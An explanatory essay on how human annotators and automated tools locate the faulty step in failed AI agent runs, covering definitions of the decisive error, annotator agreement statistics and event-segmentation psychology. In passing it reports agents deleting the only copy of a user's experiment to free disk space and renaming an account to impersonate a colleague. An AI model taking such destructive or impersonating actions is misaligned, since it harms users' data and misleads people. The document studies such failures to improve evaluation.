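# Event segmentation and where human evaluators place the fault in an AI agent's run

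## Long agent runs and the people who judge them

Event segmentation is the way people divide continuous activity into separate events. Someone who has watched a colleague make coffee will usually describe a few episodes, such as filling the kettle and grinding the beans, although the movement never stopped. Psychologists have measured this since 1973, and other researchers have studied which event people blame when a series of events ends badly. As companies hand long tasks to AI agents, it has become common for a person to read the log of a failed run and have to say which step was at fault. Both lines of research are relevant to that job.

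The psychological experiments mostly used films, stories and short written scenarios. An agent's log resembles these in some ways, since it too is a sequence of actions towards a goal, but much of what the psychology implies about people who read logs is an inference until someone tests it on logs. The facts about the runs themselves are better supported, because several research teams examined real runs in 2026, and some examined thousands.

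### Agents and their trajectories

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides an agent into three components: a large language model, a set of tools (such as a code search or a test runner), and an ordinary program that connects the two. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with the next action. The program then carries out that action with one of the tools and includes the tool's output in the next prompt. A typical run repeats this cycle dozens of times. An agent differs from a script that sends prompts in a fixed order because the model chooses the sequence of actions during the run.

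Each action an agent takes can change the environment for the next one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, stress this feedback loop because it changes what failure looks like. A conventional program often throws an error where it breaks, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions in the first step can carry on for a long time, with each later step sensible given the one before, until something stops it.

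The full record of a run is its trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence of steps, τ = (s₁, …, s_T). Each step s_t = (θ_t, a_t, o_t) consists of a thought (the model's written reasoning about what to do), an action (the command it issues) and an observation (whatever the environment returns).

Logging software numbers the steps, and conventions differ. In one travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a single model output is logged as steps 73 to 77 because it contained five separate calls to record a possible place to stay. Someone reading for meaning would probably see one event.

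### How long runs get

The 32,370 completed runs in *Interlock* (2026) averaged about 28 model turns, 42 tool calls and 84,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often only parts of words), which makes each log about as long as a novel. The 1,140 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected averaged 156 recorded steps, with a median of 145. Turns and recorded steps are different units, so the two averages can't be compared directly.

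Step counts can also mislead when most actions change nothing outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failed attempts can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log is partly a result of failure.

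As an extreme example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of its Claude agents had worked largely on their own for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, generating about six billion tokens of output. One person reading at a normal pace would need decades to get through that, but nobody had to, because Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. Few tasks have such a checker, and agents are taking on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

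### Who judges a run

An evaluator is any person who judges a trajectory, often the developer who built the agent. Hutter and Pradel think that reading the raw log is still the most common method. To test how well it works, they gave twelve participants one trajectory to interpret and two faulty agents to debug. Participants with a raw log and a tool of their own choice found 17% of the bugs. Those who used AgentStepper, a debugger that shows the run as two parallel conversations with one-sentence summaries, found 60%. Scores on the interpretation task hardly differed (64% against 67%). The study was small, and the bugs were in the agent's program, so it provides little evidence about how well people find a faulty step. The results do hint that a reader can follow a run fairly well and still miss the defect.

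Annotators, who label trajectories for a dataset, usually have no part in building the agent. Zhang and colleagues used twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science. Each read the task, the complete history and the official verdict on the run, then named the responsible role and the step where the trouble began, and explained why in writing. They knew from the outset that the run had failed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. A language model drafted the labels, and two people independently checked each failed run against the full log. Commercial vendors also supply annotators. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), professionals spent about four hours on each of 850 long computer tasks, but their job was to perform and record the tasks for automated judges to assess.

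Users generally see the least of a run. A software agent typically works on its own copy of the code, as Hutter and Pradel note, and the user receives either the finished submission or nothing. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to give users a way to report odd behaviour and to match each report with the trajectory behind it. An investigation that starts from such a report works backwards from the complaint.

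Language models now do some of the judging too. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in long runs. The best score was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task, largely on labels that people had made or checked, did better than all six, though the six have since had stronger successors. Human judgment still matters when a model reads the runs, because people supply the answers used to grade the model and some of the data used to train it.

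### What the judgments are for

The developer mostly wants to repair the agent. Some systems restart a failed run from the step identified in the diagnosis and add an explanation of the error to the prompt. Huo and colleagues warn that a vague diagnosis doesn't help the agent on its second attempt, while a very specific one may not help with related failures. Even restarting from the right step may not be enough. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs and judge whether returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been sufficient. The model judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have encountered it again.

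Developers also use evaluators' judgments to train agents. They first train a reward model on examples of good and bad behaviour so that it can score new behaviour, then train the agent to earn higher scores. If evaluators regularly point to the wrong step, the reward model learns their mistake and passes it on to the agent. The same kind of scorer can also choose among several attempts at one task. When Rahman and colleagues used theirs this way on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

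Auditors ask whether the agent did anything it should not have done, whatever the outcome. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Public interest in such oversight is growing, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents.

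### Verdicts on runs, judgments on steps, and credit assignment

The deleted experiment shows how much a verdict on a whole run can differ from a judgment on one of its steps. The verdict is either pass or fail. It takes little effort to produce, and a test suite can often do it without any human reader, but it doesn't show what happened along the way. The two can also differ in harmless ways. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. A failed run may also consist mostly of good steps.

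Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A chess player who resigns at move 60 may have lost the game at move 20, but the resignation doesn't show that. Similarly, a training algorithm that has only the final verdict can't tell which actions caused a failure, and if it discourages every action in a failed run equally, it discourages the good ones along with the bad. As a compromise, some current methods work with stretches of several steps. In *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), the stretches averaged 4.4 turns on simulated household tasks, 3.9 on online shopping and 2.2 on answering questions with a search tool. An evaluator can shorten this process by pointing to the faulty step, provided they pick the right one.

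### A forty-step example

Suppose an agent has to send a client a table of sales figures in euros. The run takes 40 steps, an ordinary length for current agents. The agent gathers the data in steps 1 to 10, checks them in steps 11 to 20, computes the table in steps 21 to 36, and sends the result and deals with the reply in steps 37 to 40. The client receives a wrong table. An evaluator could take any of four steps to be the point where the run failed.

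| Candidate fault | Step | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 6 | Gathering | The agent reads a dollar column as euros |
| Missed repair | 14 | Checking | The agent dismisses a warning that the totals do not match |
| Irreversible act | 38 | Sending | The agent emails the table to the client |
| Visible failure | 40 | Sending | The client complains |

The case is invented, but its parts have counterparts in real logs. In the travel-planning run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent made a very similar mistake. It took the nightly price of lodging for the price of a two-night stay, and repeated checks missed the error, including one that corrected a different part of the budget. The argument for blaming the original error is that everything after it depended on it. The error that settles the outcome also seems normally to come early. In half of the failed runs that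 Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had made it by step 7.

There is also a good case for placing the fault at step 14. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure became apparent. In 41 of these no agent ever mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and went on unchanged, as the agent with the sales table does. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with successful runs suggests that failed runs differ more in how agents respond to warnings than in whether warnings appear. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one such signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, against 37% of the failed runs.

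Until it sent the email at step 38, the agent could still have corrected the table without anyone outside noticing. The email turned a mistake in a file into harm to a client. There is less evidence about steps of this kind, because in 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system. The account that the agent renamed "Alex Turner" and the deleted experiment show that such steps occur, but not how often.

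The complaint at step 40 is an odd candidate because it isn't something the agent did. It only marks the first point at which anyone can see that something went wrong, which may come late. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a command to enter a folder failed silently at step 2, the agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Still, a user's knowledge of the run starts with the complaint, and an evaluator who reads backwards from it will reach the email long before the misread column.

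Wang and colleagues offer one clue, from real runs, about which of the four people choose. They compared the step that human annotators had marked in 88 failures with the origin that their language model identified. The two coincided in 40 runs, and the origin came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When the origin came earlier, the plan or the list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step only acted on it. This doesn't show that the annotators were wrong, because they were told to mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which need not be the origin.

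A wrong choice still has consequences. A developer who blames step 38 may add a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before it sends an email. The person confirming will see a tidy table, and the dollar figures will go out anyway. A developer who blames step 14 gets an agent that heeds warnings. That would have saved this run, but it won't help with the next misread column if no warning appears. If the label goes into a reward model, blaming step 38 teaches the agent not to send the table, even though the client wanted it sent. An auditor who stops at step 6 will record a misread spreadsheet and may never ask why the agent could send figures to a client after dismissing a warning about them.

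## What counts as the fault, and how far annotators agree

An evaluator could defend any of the four candidate steps in the sales-table run because "the fault" has no settled meaning. Researchers who build datasets of failed runs have to choose one, or their annotators would be answering different questions. Many use the decisive error, a mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition still leaves several choices to the annotator. Agreement between annotators varies a good deal across datasets, and some published figures overstate it.

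### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the definition together with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work as a team. They write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Now take a mistaken action at step t and replace it with a correct one. Everything before step t stays as it was, and the later actions change to fit the correction. If τ^(t) is the resulting run, then

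Δₜ(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0, and Δₜ(τ) = 0 otherwise.

A step with Δₜ(τ) = 1 is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and in that case the fault is the earliest:

t* = min {t : Δₜ(τ) = 1}.

The full notation also records which agent acted at step t, because the dataset names the responsible agent as well as the step.

Several steps of the sales run pass this test. The client gets the right table if the agent reads the column correctly at step 6, or if it takes the warning at step 14 seriously and traces the mismatch back to the dollar column. The agent could also have checked the table again before sending the email at step 38, although it is debatable whether sending it was a mistake, since the client had asked for the table. The complaint at step 40 doesn't count because the agent didn't make it. The earliest step that passes is therefore step 6.

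The test gives no reason to choose step 6 over step 14. Correcting either one would have been enough, and if the rule chose the latest such step instead of the earliest, the fault would be step 14 or step 38. Zhang, Yin and colleagues present "earliest" as their way of handling runs with several decisive errors. The convention is sensible because it gives a single answer and usually identifies the point where the wrong information came in. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, use the same rule and call the root cause "unique by definition". The uniqueness comes from the definition and not from the run, so an annotator who marks step 14 departs from the convention but gets no fact about the run wrong.

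### What happens after the correction

The test also depends on how the run continues after step t is corrected. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that means every later step goes right, almost any mistake counts as decisive. Suppose the agent had mistyped a file name at step 3 and fixed it at step 4. If step 3 is corrected and every later step goes right, including step 6, the client gets a correct table. Step 3 would then be the earliest decisive error, although it had nothing to do with the failure.

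Annotators can avoid this result by changing later steps only as far as the correction requires. Correcting the file name at step 3 then leaves the misread column at step 6, and the run still fails. But this narrower reading works poorly for compound errors. If the agent had also left a sales region out of the data at step 9, correcting only the currency or only the missing region would still give a wrong table. No step would be decisive, so the formula would return nothing.

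In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to the counterfactual test partly for this reason. They also point out that annotators can't carry out the test, because they have no perfect replacement action and no way to regenerate the run from the corrected step. Annotators instead record an estimate of what would have happened.

In a third version of the test, described by Jin and colleagues, the agent itself continues from the corrected step. The agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the result is a probability rather than a yes or no.

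### Rival definitions

The simplest alternative is to count the first error of any kind as the fault. An annotator reads forward and stops at the first mistake, which in the sales run, with the mistyped file name added, is step 3. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total. Three computer-science undergraduates marked every local error, meaning a step that conflicted with the task, an earlier observation or the agent's own claims. They found 381, or 7.62 per run, so more than a quarter of all steps contained one. In each run, one error was critical according to the dataset the run came from. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205 (61.9%), while 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count.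 Because so many errors were repaired or harmless, an annotator who stops at the first will probably often choose one that made no difference.

These percentages are rough. A step counted as an error only if all three students marked it, so 381 may be too low. The students' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.538 for whether a step was an error and only 0.378 for what became of the error. Qi and colleagues state that they kept a label for what became of an error only when all three students agreed, yet the three groups add up to all 331 errors. With a kappa that low, the students must have disagreed about some errors, and it is unclear how those cases were settled. Still, the general picture fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most successful runs also contained an error from which the agent recovered.

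Yeh and colleagues prefer to mark all contributing steps. A step counts if it was wrong given what came before, the agent didn't correct it later, and it contributed to the failure, even if correcting it would not have saved the run. In the sales run, this gives steps 6 and 14, perhaps step 38, and also step 9 if the agent left out a region. The definition handles compound errors, but it gives the developer a list when a single starting point might be more useful. Annotators must also rely heavily on their own judgment to decide whether a step "contributed".

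Including every consequence of a mistake can make a list of faults very long. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the sales run, that covers steps 6 and 14, the computation in steps 21 to 36, and the email, which makes at least 19 of the 40 steps. Fan and colleagues report that 62.6% of the steps were harmful in failed runs on GAIA, a set of research tasks, but the agents may have made fewer separate mistakes than that.

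One could also look for the most serious mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues come close to this in describing their work on Who&When. Their annotators often found mistakes by several agents in one run and had to select the most severe, and they concede that severity can be subjective. The formula has no term for severity, so the labels may reflect a mixture of "earliest" and "worst". In the sales run, an annotator who thinks ignoring a warning is worse than misreading a column would choose step 14, while one who thinks mainly of the harm to the client would choose step 38.

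*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how serious a fault is by how much it lowers the agent's chance of success. Let V(hₜ) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with its remaining budget. The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the step's share of responsibility is that loss divided by the probability of success at the start. In a failed run the probability ends at zero, so the shares add up to one.

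Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent succeeds at the sales task 80% of the time. Misreading the column at step 6 lowers its chances to 50%, since the checks may still catch the error. Dismissing the warning at step 14 lowers them to 10%, and the email at step 38 lowers them to zero. Step 6 then has 37.5% of the responsibility, step 14 has 50%, and step 38 has 12.5%. Step 14 is the worst step, although step 6 is the earliest decisive error.

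Shen and colleagues estimated these probabilities for 47 failed coding runs by restarting the agent from rebuilt intermediate states, an average of 331 times per run. But the measure describes only one agent. If this agent nearly always misread dollar columns, its chances of success would already be poor before step 6, and step 6 would barely lower them. The measure is useful for deciding where to restart the agent, but a developer would still want to know about the misread column.

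Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, place the fault at the earliest step after which no feasible continuation succeeds. In the sales run, the agent can still repair the table until it sends the email, so by this definition the fault is step 38. But they add a rule that if a component had the job of catching an earlier error and missed it, the fault is the step where it missed it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, a verifier lets it through two steps later, and they blame the verifier. By this rule, the fault in the sales run is step 14. The rule and the definition agree only if nobody could be expected to look again after the missed check.

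| Definition | Fault in the sales run |
|---|---|
| First error of any kind | Step 3 (the mistyped file name) |
| Earliest decisive error | Step 6 |
| All contributing steps | Steps 6 and 14, perhaps 38 |
| A mistake and everything that depends on it | At least 19 steps |
| Largest loss in the chance of success | Step 14 (with the invented probabilities) |
| Failure becomes inevitable | Step 38 |
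| Missed duty to catch the error | Step 14 |

### Costly repairs and missing checks

Some failures don't fit any of these definitions well. The agent could instead heed the warning at step 14, reload the data and recompute everything correctly, but reach a 40-step limit before it can send the table to the client. An annotator who has learned to ignore repaired errors would then have no error to mark. The counterfactual test handles this case better, because without the misreading the agent would have finished in time.

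Qi and colleagues built an automated fault finder, TrajDebug, that still considers a repaired error as the possible fault if the repair took more than half of the run. In one case, an airline's booking agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations at step 13, an error that TrajDebug kept under consideration for this reason. At step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only one of a customer's two flights to business class, which the airline's rules didn't allow, and it spent most of the remaining steps on payments that couldn't go through. The human label and TrajDebug both put the fault at step 25. Qi and colleagues argue that correcting step 13 would have left the impossible upgrade in place. That is right if later steps change only as much as the correction requires. If everything after step 13 goes perfectly, the agent doesn't offer the upgrade either, and step 13 is the earliest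 decisive error.

Omissions are even harder to locate. Suppose no warning appeared and the agent never checked which currency the column was in. The formula replaces one action with another, but here there is no wrong action to replace. A check at any point between steps 7 and 37 would have saved the table. The earliest point is step 7, when there was nothing odd about moving on to the next file. Chen and colleagues' rule about roles works better because it places the omission where the check was due, but it only helps if some component was responsible for checking. Such cases aren't rare. Among the critical errors in Qi and colleagues' coding runs, 9.3% were failures to verify, and Zhao and colleagues attribute 14.9% of decisive errors to a requirement that the agent ignored or forgot.

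When the fault is an omission, a range of steps may describe its location better than a single step number. The two annotators of *Fine-MFA* (2026), a dataset of runs by agents that also process images, mark the interval in which the error arose, the evidence for it, and how it spread to later steps.

What counts as an omission also depends on what the evaluator thinks a good run looks like. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that an agent could answer by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expects the agent to search first will see a fault where another sees a reasonable plan. Kim and colleagues therefore treat several answers about the fault as valid.

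### How long errors stay hidden

The first visible sign of an error can appear many steps after the error itself. Zhao and colleagues recorded three steps for each of 1,184 failed coding runs: the step where the decisive error occurred, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the step where trouble was first observable. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16. The agent's window for repairing the damage, between the first two of these steps, had a median length of only one step, although their medians are five steps apart. (The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.) There was no gap in 39% of the runs, while in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues set the end of this window based on what the agent did, so a more careful agent might have had longer.

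The delay was longer in a study of desktop tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six models on tasks that often involved several applications. It defines the root cause as the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which the task could still have succeeded. About four fifths of the root causes were mistakes in perception, planning or deciding when to stop, rather than slips such as a wrong click. These mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step.

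Hu and colleagues then returned agents to their own failed runs at various points after the error, without telling them that anything was wrong. Depending on the model, the agents noticed a problem in 20% to 38% of cases. When the error had started in a different application, they failed to return to that application in 67% of attempts and often only tidied up what was on the screen. A human evaluator with the full log has an advantage over these agents, which could see only the last 20 screenshots. But anyone who starts from the visible problem still has to read back through a dozen or more steps that look normal.

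### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa or alpha, both of which correct for chance. Kappa is κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate that chance would produce.

| Source | What annotators marked | Agreement | Drafts by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Earliest decisive error in 184 runs | No coefficient; 15–30% of labels uncertain | None reported |
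| Chen and colleagues | Step where failure becomes inevitable in 220 runs | Alpha 0.64 (0.72 for the responsible agent) | None reported |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Earliest decisive error in 400 runs | Kappa 0.91 | Three models |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Earliest decisive error in 86 runs | Kappa 0.67 | Three models |
| Fan and colleagues | A label for every step in 1,000 runs | Kappa 0.767 (89.1% before correction) | Three models |
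| Zhao and colleagues | Several labels for 1,184 failed runs | Kappa 0.78–0.94, depending on the label | One model |

The table can't serve as a ranking because the annotators had different tasks. For Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs, or roughly 27 minutes per run. Only one expert labeled each run in the first round, so there is no kappa. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The final labels are unanimous, but that is weak evidence of how often three people would have chosen the same step independently.

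Incomplete logs may have been part of the difficulty. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the full instructions and context each agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from the outputs alone. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, includes the inputs. Its three annotators agreed better on the responsible agent (alpha 0.72) than on the step (0.64), as expected with far fewer agents than steps. However, Chen and colleagues report dividing the runs evenly among the annotators. Alpha requires at least two labels for the same run, so it is unclear how many runs the figures cover.

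The highest agreement figure for locating a single step comes from TrajErrBench, the dataset that Qi and colleagues built alongside TrajDebug. Three annotators read each run. Their kappa was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120. The drop may be due to length, since longer runs have more steps to disagree about, but the tasks also differed. A booking agent that breaks a written rule leaves clearer evidence than a coding agent that chooses a poor design.

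The agreement figure for coding is also too high, because Qi and colleagues calculated it after dropping the runs in which no two annotators had chosen the same step. That left 86 of the 110 coding runs, or 78%, with a usable label for the step. Their main text gives the impression that the share was 91.9%, but the appendix shows that this percentage is for a different label, the kind of information that the error contradicted.

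A rough correction to their figures is to include the 24 dropped runs, in which no two annotators picked the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time in the other 86 runs, so they agreed about 52% of the time across all 110. The same figures show how often all three agreed. At least two annotators agreed in each of the 86 runs, so one pair in three matches even when the third annotator dissents. For the average to be 66.7%, all three must have agreed in half of those runs, or 43, which is 39% of the original 110.

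Correcting for chance makes almost no difference here (kappa is 0.67 and the raw rate is 66.7%), because two people who pick at random from 120 steps will hardly ever pick the same one. The correction matters much more for AgentProcessBench, where annotators chose among three labels. A raw rate of 89.1% and a kappa of 0.767 imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance alone. Under the rule that a mistake spoils every step that depends on it, two annotators who agree on where a mistake began will also agree on many of the steps after it, and one early disagreement can lead to many more.

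Several teams also showed their annotators draft annotations from language models. This can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, because two people who read the same draft may both accept the same wrong answer. Qi and colleagues tested for this by comparing the drafts with the final labels. On coding runs, the three models' drafts picked the same step as the final label in 31%, 49% and 56% of cases, so the annotators didn't copy any one model throughout. They could still have followed different models on different runs. To rule that out, we would need to know what share of the final labels matched none of the three drafts.

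Fan and colleagues ran a better test, in which a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing any drafts. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, while the original annotators agreed with each other on 89.1%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the drafts mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The small gap supports them, but the new labels were compared with a version that the first annotators had already discussed and reconciled, so the 84.06% does not quite measure how well two people agree without help. Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators also worked from a draft, report no such comparison alongside their high kappas.

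The study by In and colleagues went furthest in preserving disagreement. The team interviewed and tested candidates, hired three experts, and had each judge every step of 289 runs independently. The experts disagreed about which step was faulty in up to about 60% of cases. The team ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them as faulty, so a developer can start with the steps that all three marked.

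### How well automated fault finders do

Researchers also test automated fault finders against human labels. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' best method found the right step in 14.2% of Who&When runs. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues reached 45.4% on Who&When's automatically assembled teams and 33.3% on its hand-built team. Always choosing the first step would score 16.1% and 1.7%, respectively. Their method uses a small network that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes the log. On TraceElephant, it scored 35.7% and 27.0% on two groups of runs.

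The same method scored much higher on two datasets, finding 84.1% of the faults in AFTraj-2K and 91.4% in Who&When Pro. In both cases, Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from the same dataset. The errors in Who&When Pro were also inserted deliberately, and inserted errors may stand out in ways that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains such cues, and that in AFTraj the mix of failure types determines which method scores highest. Scores on natural failures are a better guide to what a developer can expect.

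Scores on TraceElephant also depend on how much information a tool gets. With the inputs included, the best tool that Chen and colleagues tested on fixed logs found the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% from outputs alone. It reached 33% when it could also replay parts of the run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, removed the inputs to make the logs match those in Who&When.

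According to In and colleagues, the low scores are due mainly to the benchmarks, which accept only one answer where several may be reasonable. This is fair for long coding runs, where annotators often disagree, but ambiguity can't explain all of the low scores. On the customer-service runs in TrajErrBench, two annotators chose the same step 91% of the time, but TrajDebug found the faulty step in only 53% of runs. On the coding runs, it found the step in 24%, whereas a typical annotator matched the majority label about 83% of the time (calculated from the unanimous and divided cases).

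That comparison favors the annotators, because they helped create the majority label and knew which software tests had failed. When GPT-5.4 was given the same information about the tests to write its drafts for the annotators, it matched the final label in 56% of the coding runs. Without that information, it matched in 10%. Some of the difference must come from the information about failed tests, and some may come from annotators accepting the draft.

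Newer models don't always agree either. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in coding runs. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 marked the same step in 21 of 57 runs. The two newest, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly always agreed with each other, but they also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Shen and colleagues count these as false alarms, but some may be correct, since many successful runs contain an error that the agent later repairs.

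### Do annotators err early or late?

Kappa and alpha, as these teams use them, treat a disagreement between steps 6 and 7 the same as one between steps 6 and 38, and they don't show which annotator chose the later step. None of the datasets described here reports whether annotators who disagree tend to do so because one marks the origin of the fault and another marks a later symptom, or whether one kind of annotator consistently marks later steps. It should be possible to find out from the data of In and colleagues, who kept each expert's labels.

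Comparing human labels with a separately identified origin is of limited help. When Wang and colleagues did this for Who&When, they counted a mismatch as a real disagreement only if the origin came after the human label, because an origin can naturally precede the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. So a label that comes after the origin doesn't show that the annotator was late by the dataset's own definition.

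Shen and colleagues provide a better clue because they can compare labels with measured drops in the agent's chance of success. They asked one person with a background in software engineering to mark the first mistake in 30 failed runs, mixed with 10 successful ones. The person found a mistake in 23 of the failed runs. Three of the marks came before the largest drop, two coincided with it, and 18 came after it. Ten of those 18 came after the agent's chance of success had almost certainly fallen below 15%. The four language models' marks were much more evenly split, with 67 before the largest drop and 88 after it, though on a larger set of runs.

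This is the most direct evidence so far that a human reader may place the fault too late, at least if the fault is defined as the step that did the most harm to the run. But it comes from one person reading one agent's runs. Unlike the annotators of Who&When, TraceElephant and TrajErrBench, that person didn't know which runs had failed. Knowing the outcome could lead annotators to place the fault earlier or later.

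## How people divide activity into events

People usually group a long sequence into episodes rather than take it in one item at a time, but Shen and colleagues' human reader had to pick one step out of a long run. An evaluator who remembers that the sales agent collected the data, checked them, built the table and sent it has divided forty steps into four parts. Where those divisions fall may affect which steps the evaluator looks at closely and which ones they connect. None of the experiments described here tested this on an agent's log.

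### The button-press task

The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method in 1973. People watch a film of somebody doing something, often an everyday task, and press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. The experimenter leaves it to them to decide what counts as a unit, but can ask for a particular grain. The coarse instruction asks for the largest units that seem natural and meaningful, and the fine instruction asks for the smallest. (Newtson was also interested in how grain affects what observers conclude about the person they are watching.)

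In *The Shape of Action*, Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011) had forty students divide films of ordinary activities, such as cleaning a dorm room or assembling a television cart, at three levels of detail. On average, the students marked a boundary every 6.8 seconds at the finest level, every 16 seconds at the middle level and every 42 seconds at the coarsest.

People can divide an activity coarsely, into large units, or finely, into small ones, and the coarse boundaries tend to coincide with fine ones. For example, someone dividing a film of bed-making coarsely might mark a boundary when the bottom sheet is on. A fine division would separate spreading the sheet, tucking in the corners and smoothing it out, and the smoothing ends at that same boundary. *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events* (Zacks, Tversky and Iyer, 2001) found that small units fitted inside large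 ones even though people segmented the videos coarsely and finely on separate viewings and could have chosen unrelated moments. The fit improved when viewers described the activity as they watched.

Hard and colleagues found the same nesting. On average, their students' coarse boundaries were 1.7 seconds from the nearest middle-grain boundary, compared with 6.4 seconds expected by chance. Before they started, the students had seen examples of activities broken into parts and subparts, which may have encouraged them to nest their units.

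### Measuring agreement against chance

Segmentation agreement is how closely one person's boundaries match those of a group. Researchers often divide a film into one-second bins, note the bins in which each person pressed a button to mark a boundary, and compare each person's record with the group's. Zacks (2008), in *Event perception*, reports good agreement about where boundaries fall in household films, professional cinema, simple animations, stories and music.

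People agree much less about how many boundaries there are than about where they fall. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, analysed responses from 205 people who had listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story. The listeners marked about 26 boundaries on average, but individual counts ranged from 3 to 86. People can agree on location and still differ this much in number because some boundaries are much more obvious than others. Lee and Chen (2024), in *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, measure a boundary's strength by the share of observers who mark it, and note that people recognise the strongest boundaries whether they are marking large events or small ones.

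Anyone who presses the button often enough will land near another boundary by accident, so a measure of agreement needs a baseline. Zacks, Tversky and Iyer developed one for the distance between coarse and fine boundaries. The researcher measures how far each coarse boundary is from the nearest fine one, averages these distances, and compares the result with the average that chance would produce. Suppose that a coarse boundary placed by chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the last fine boundary. If the fine boundaries are at p₁, …, pₙ, the expected distance is

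D = [p₁²/2 + Σ((pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)/2)²] / pₙ.

The first term covers points before p₁. Their nearest boundary is p₁, at an average distance of p₁/2, and a random point falls before p₁ with probability p₁/pₙ. Multiplying the two gives p₁²/(2pₙ). A point between two fine boundaries is at most half the gap from the nearer one, and on average a quarter of the gap away. Multiplying this average by the chance of landing in the gap gives the square of half the gap, divided by pₙ.

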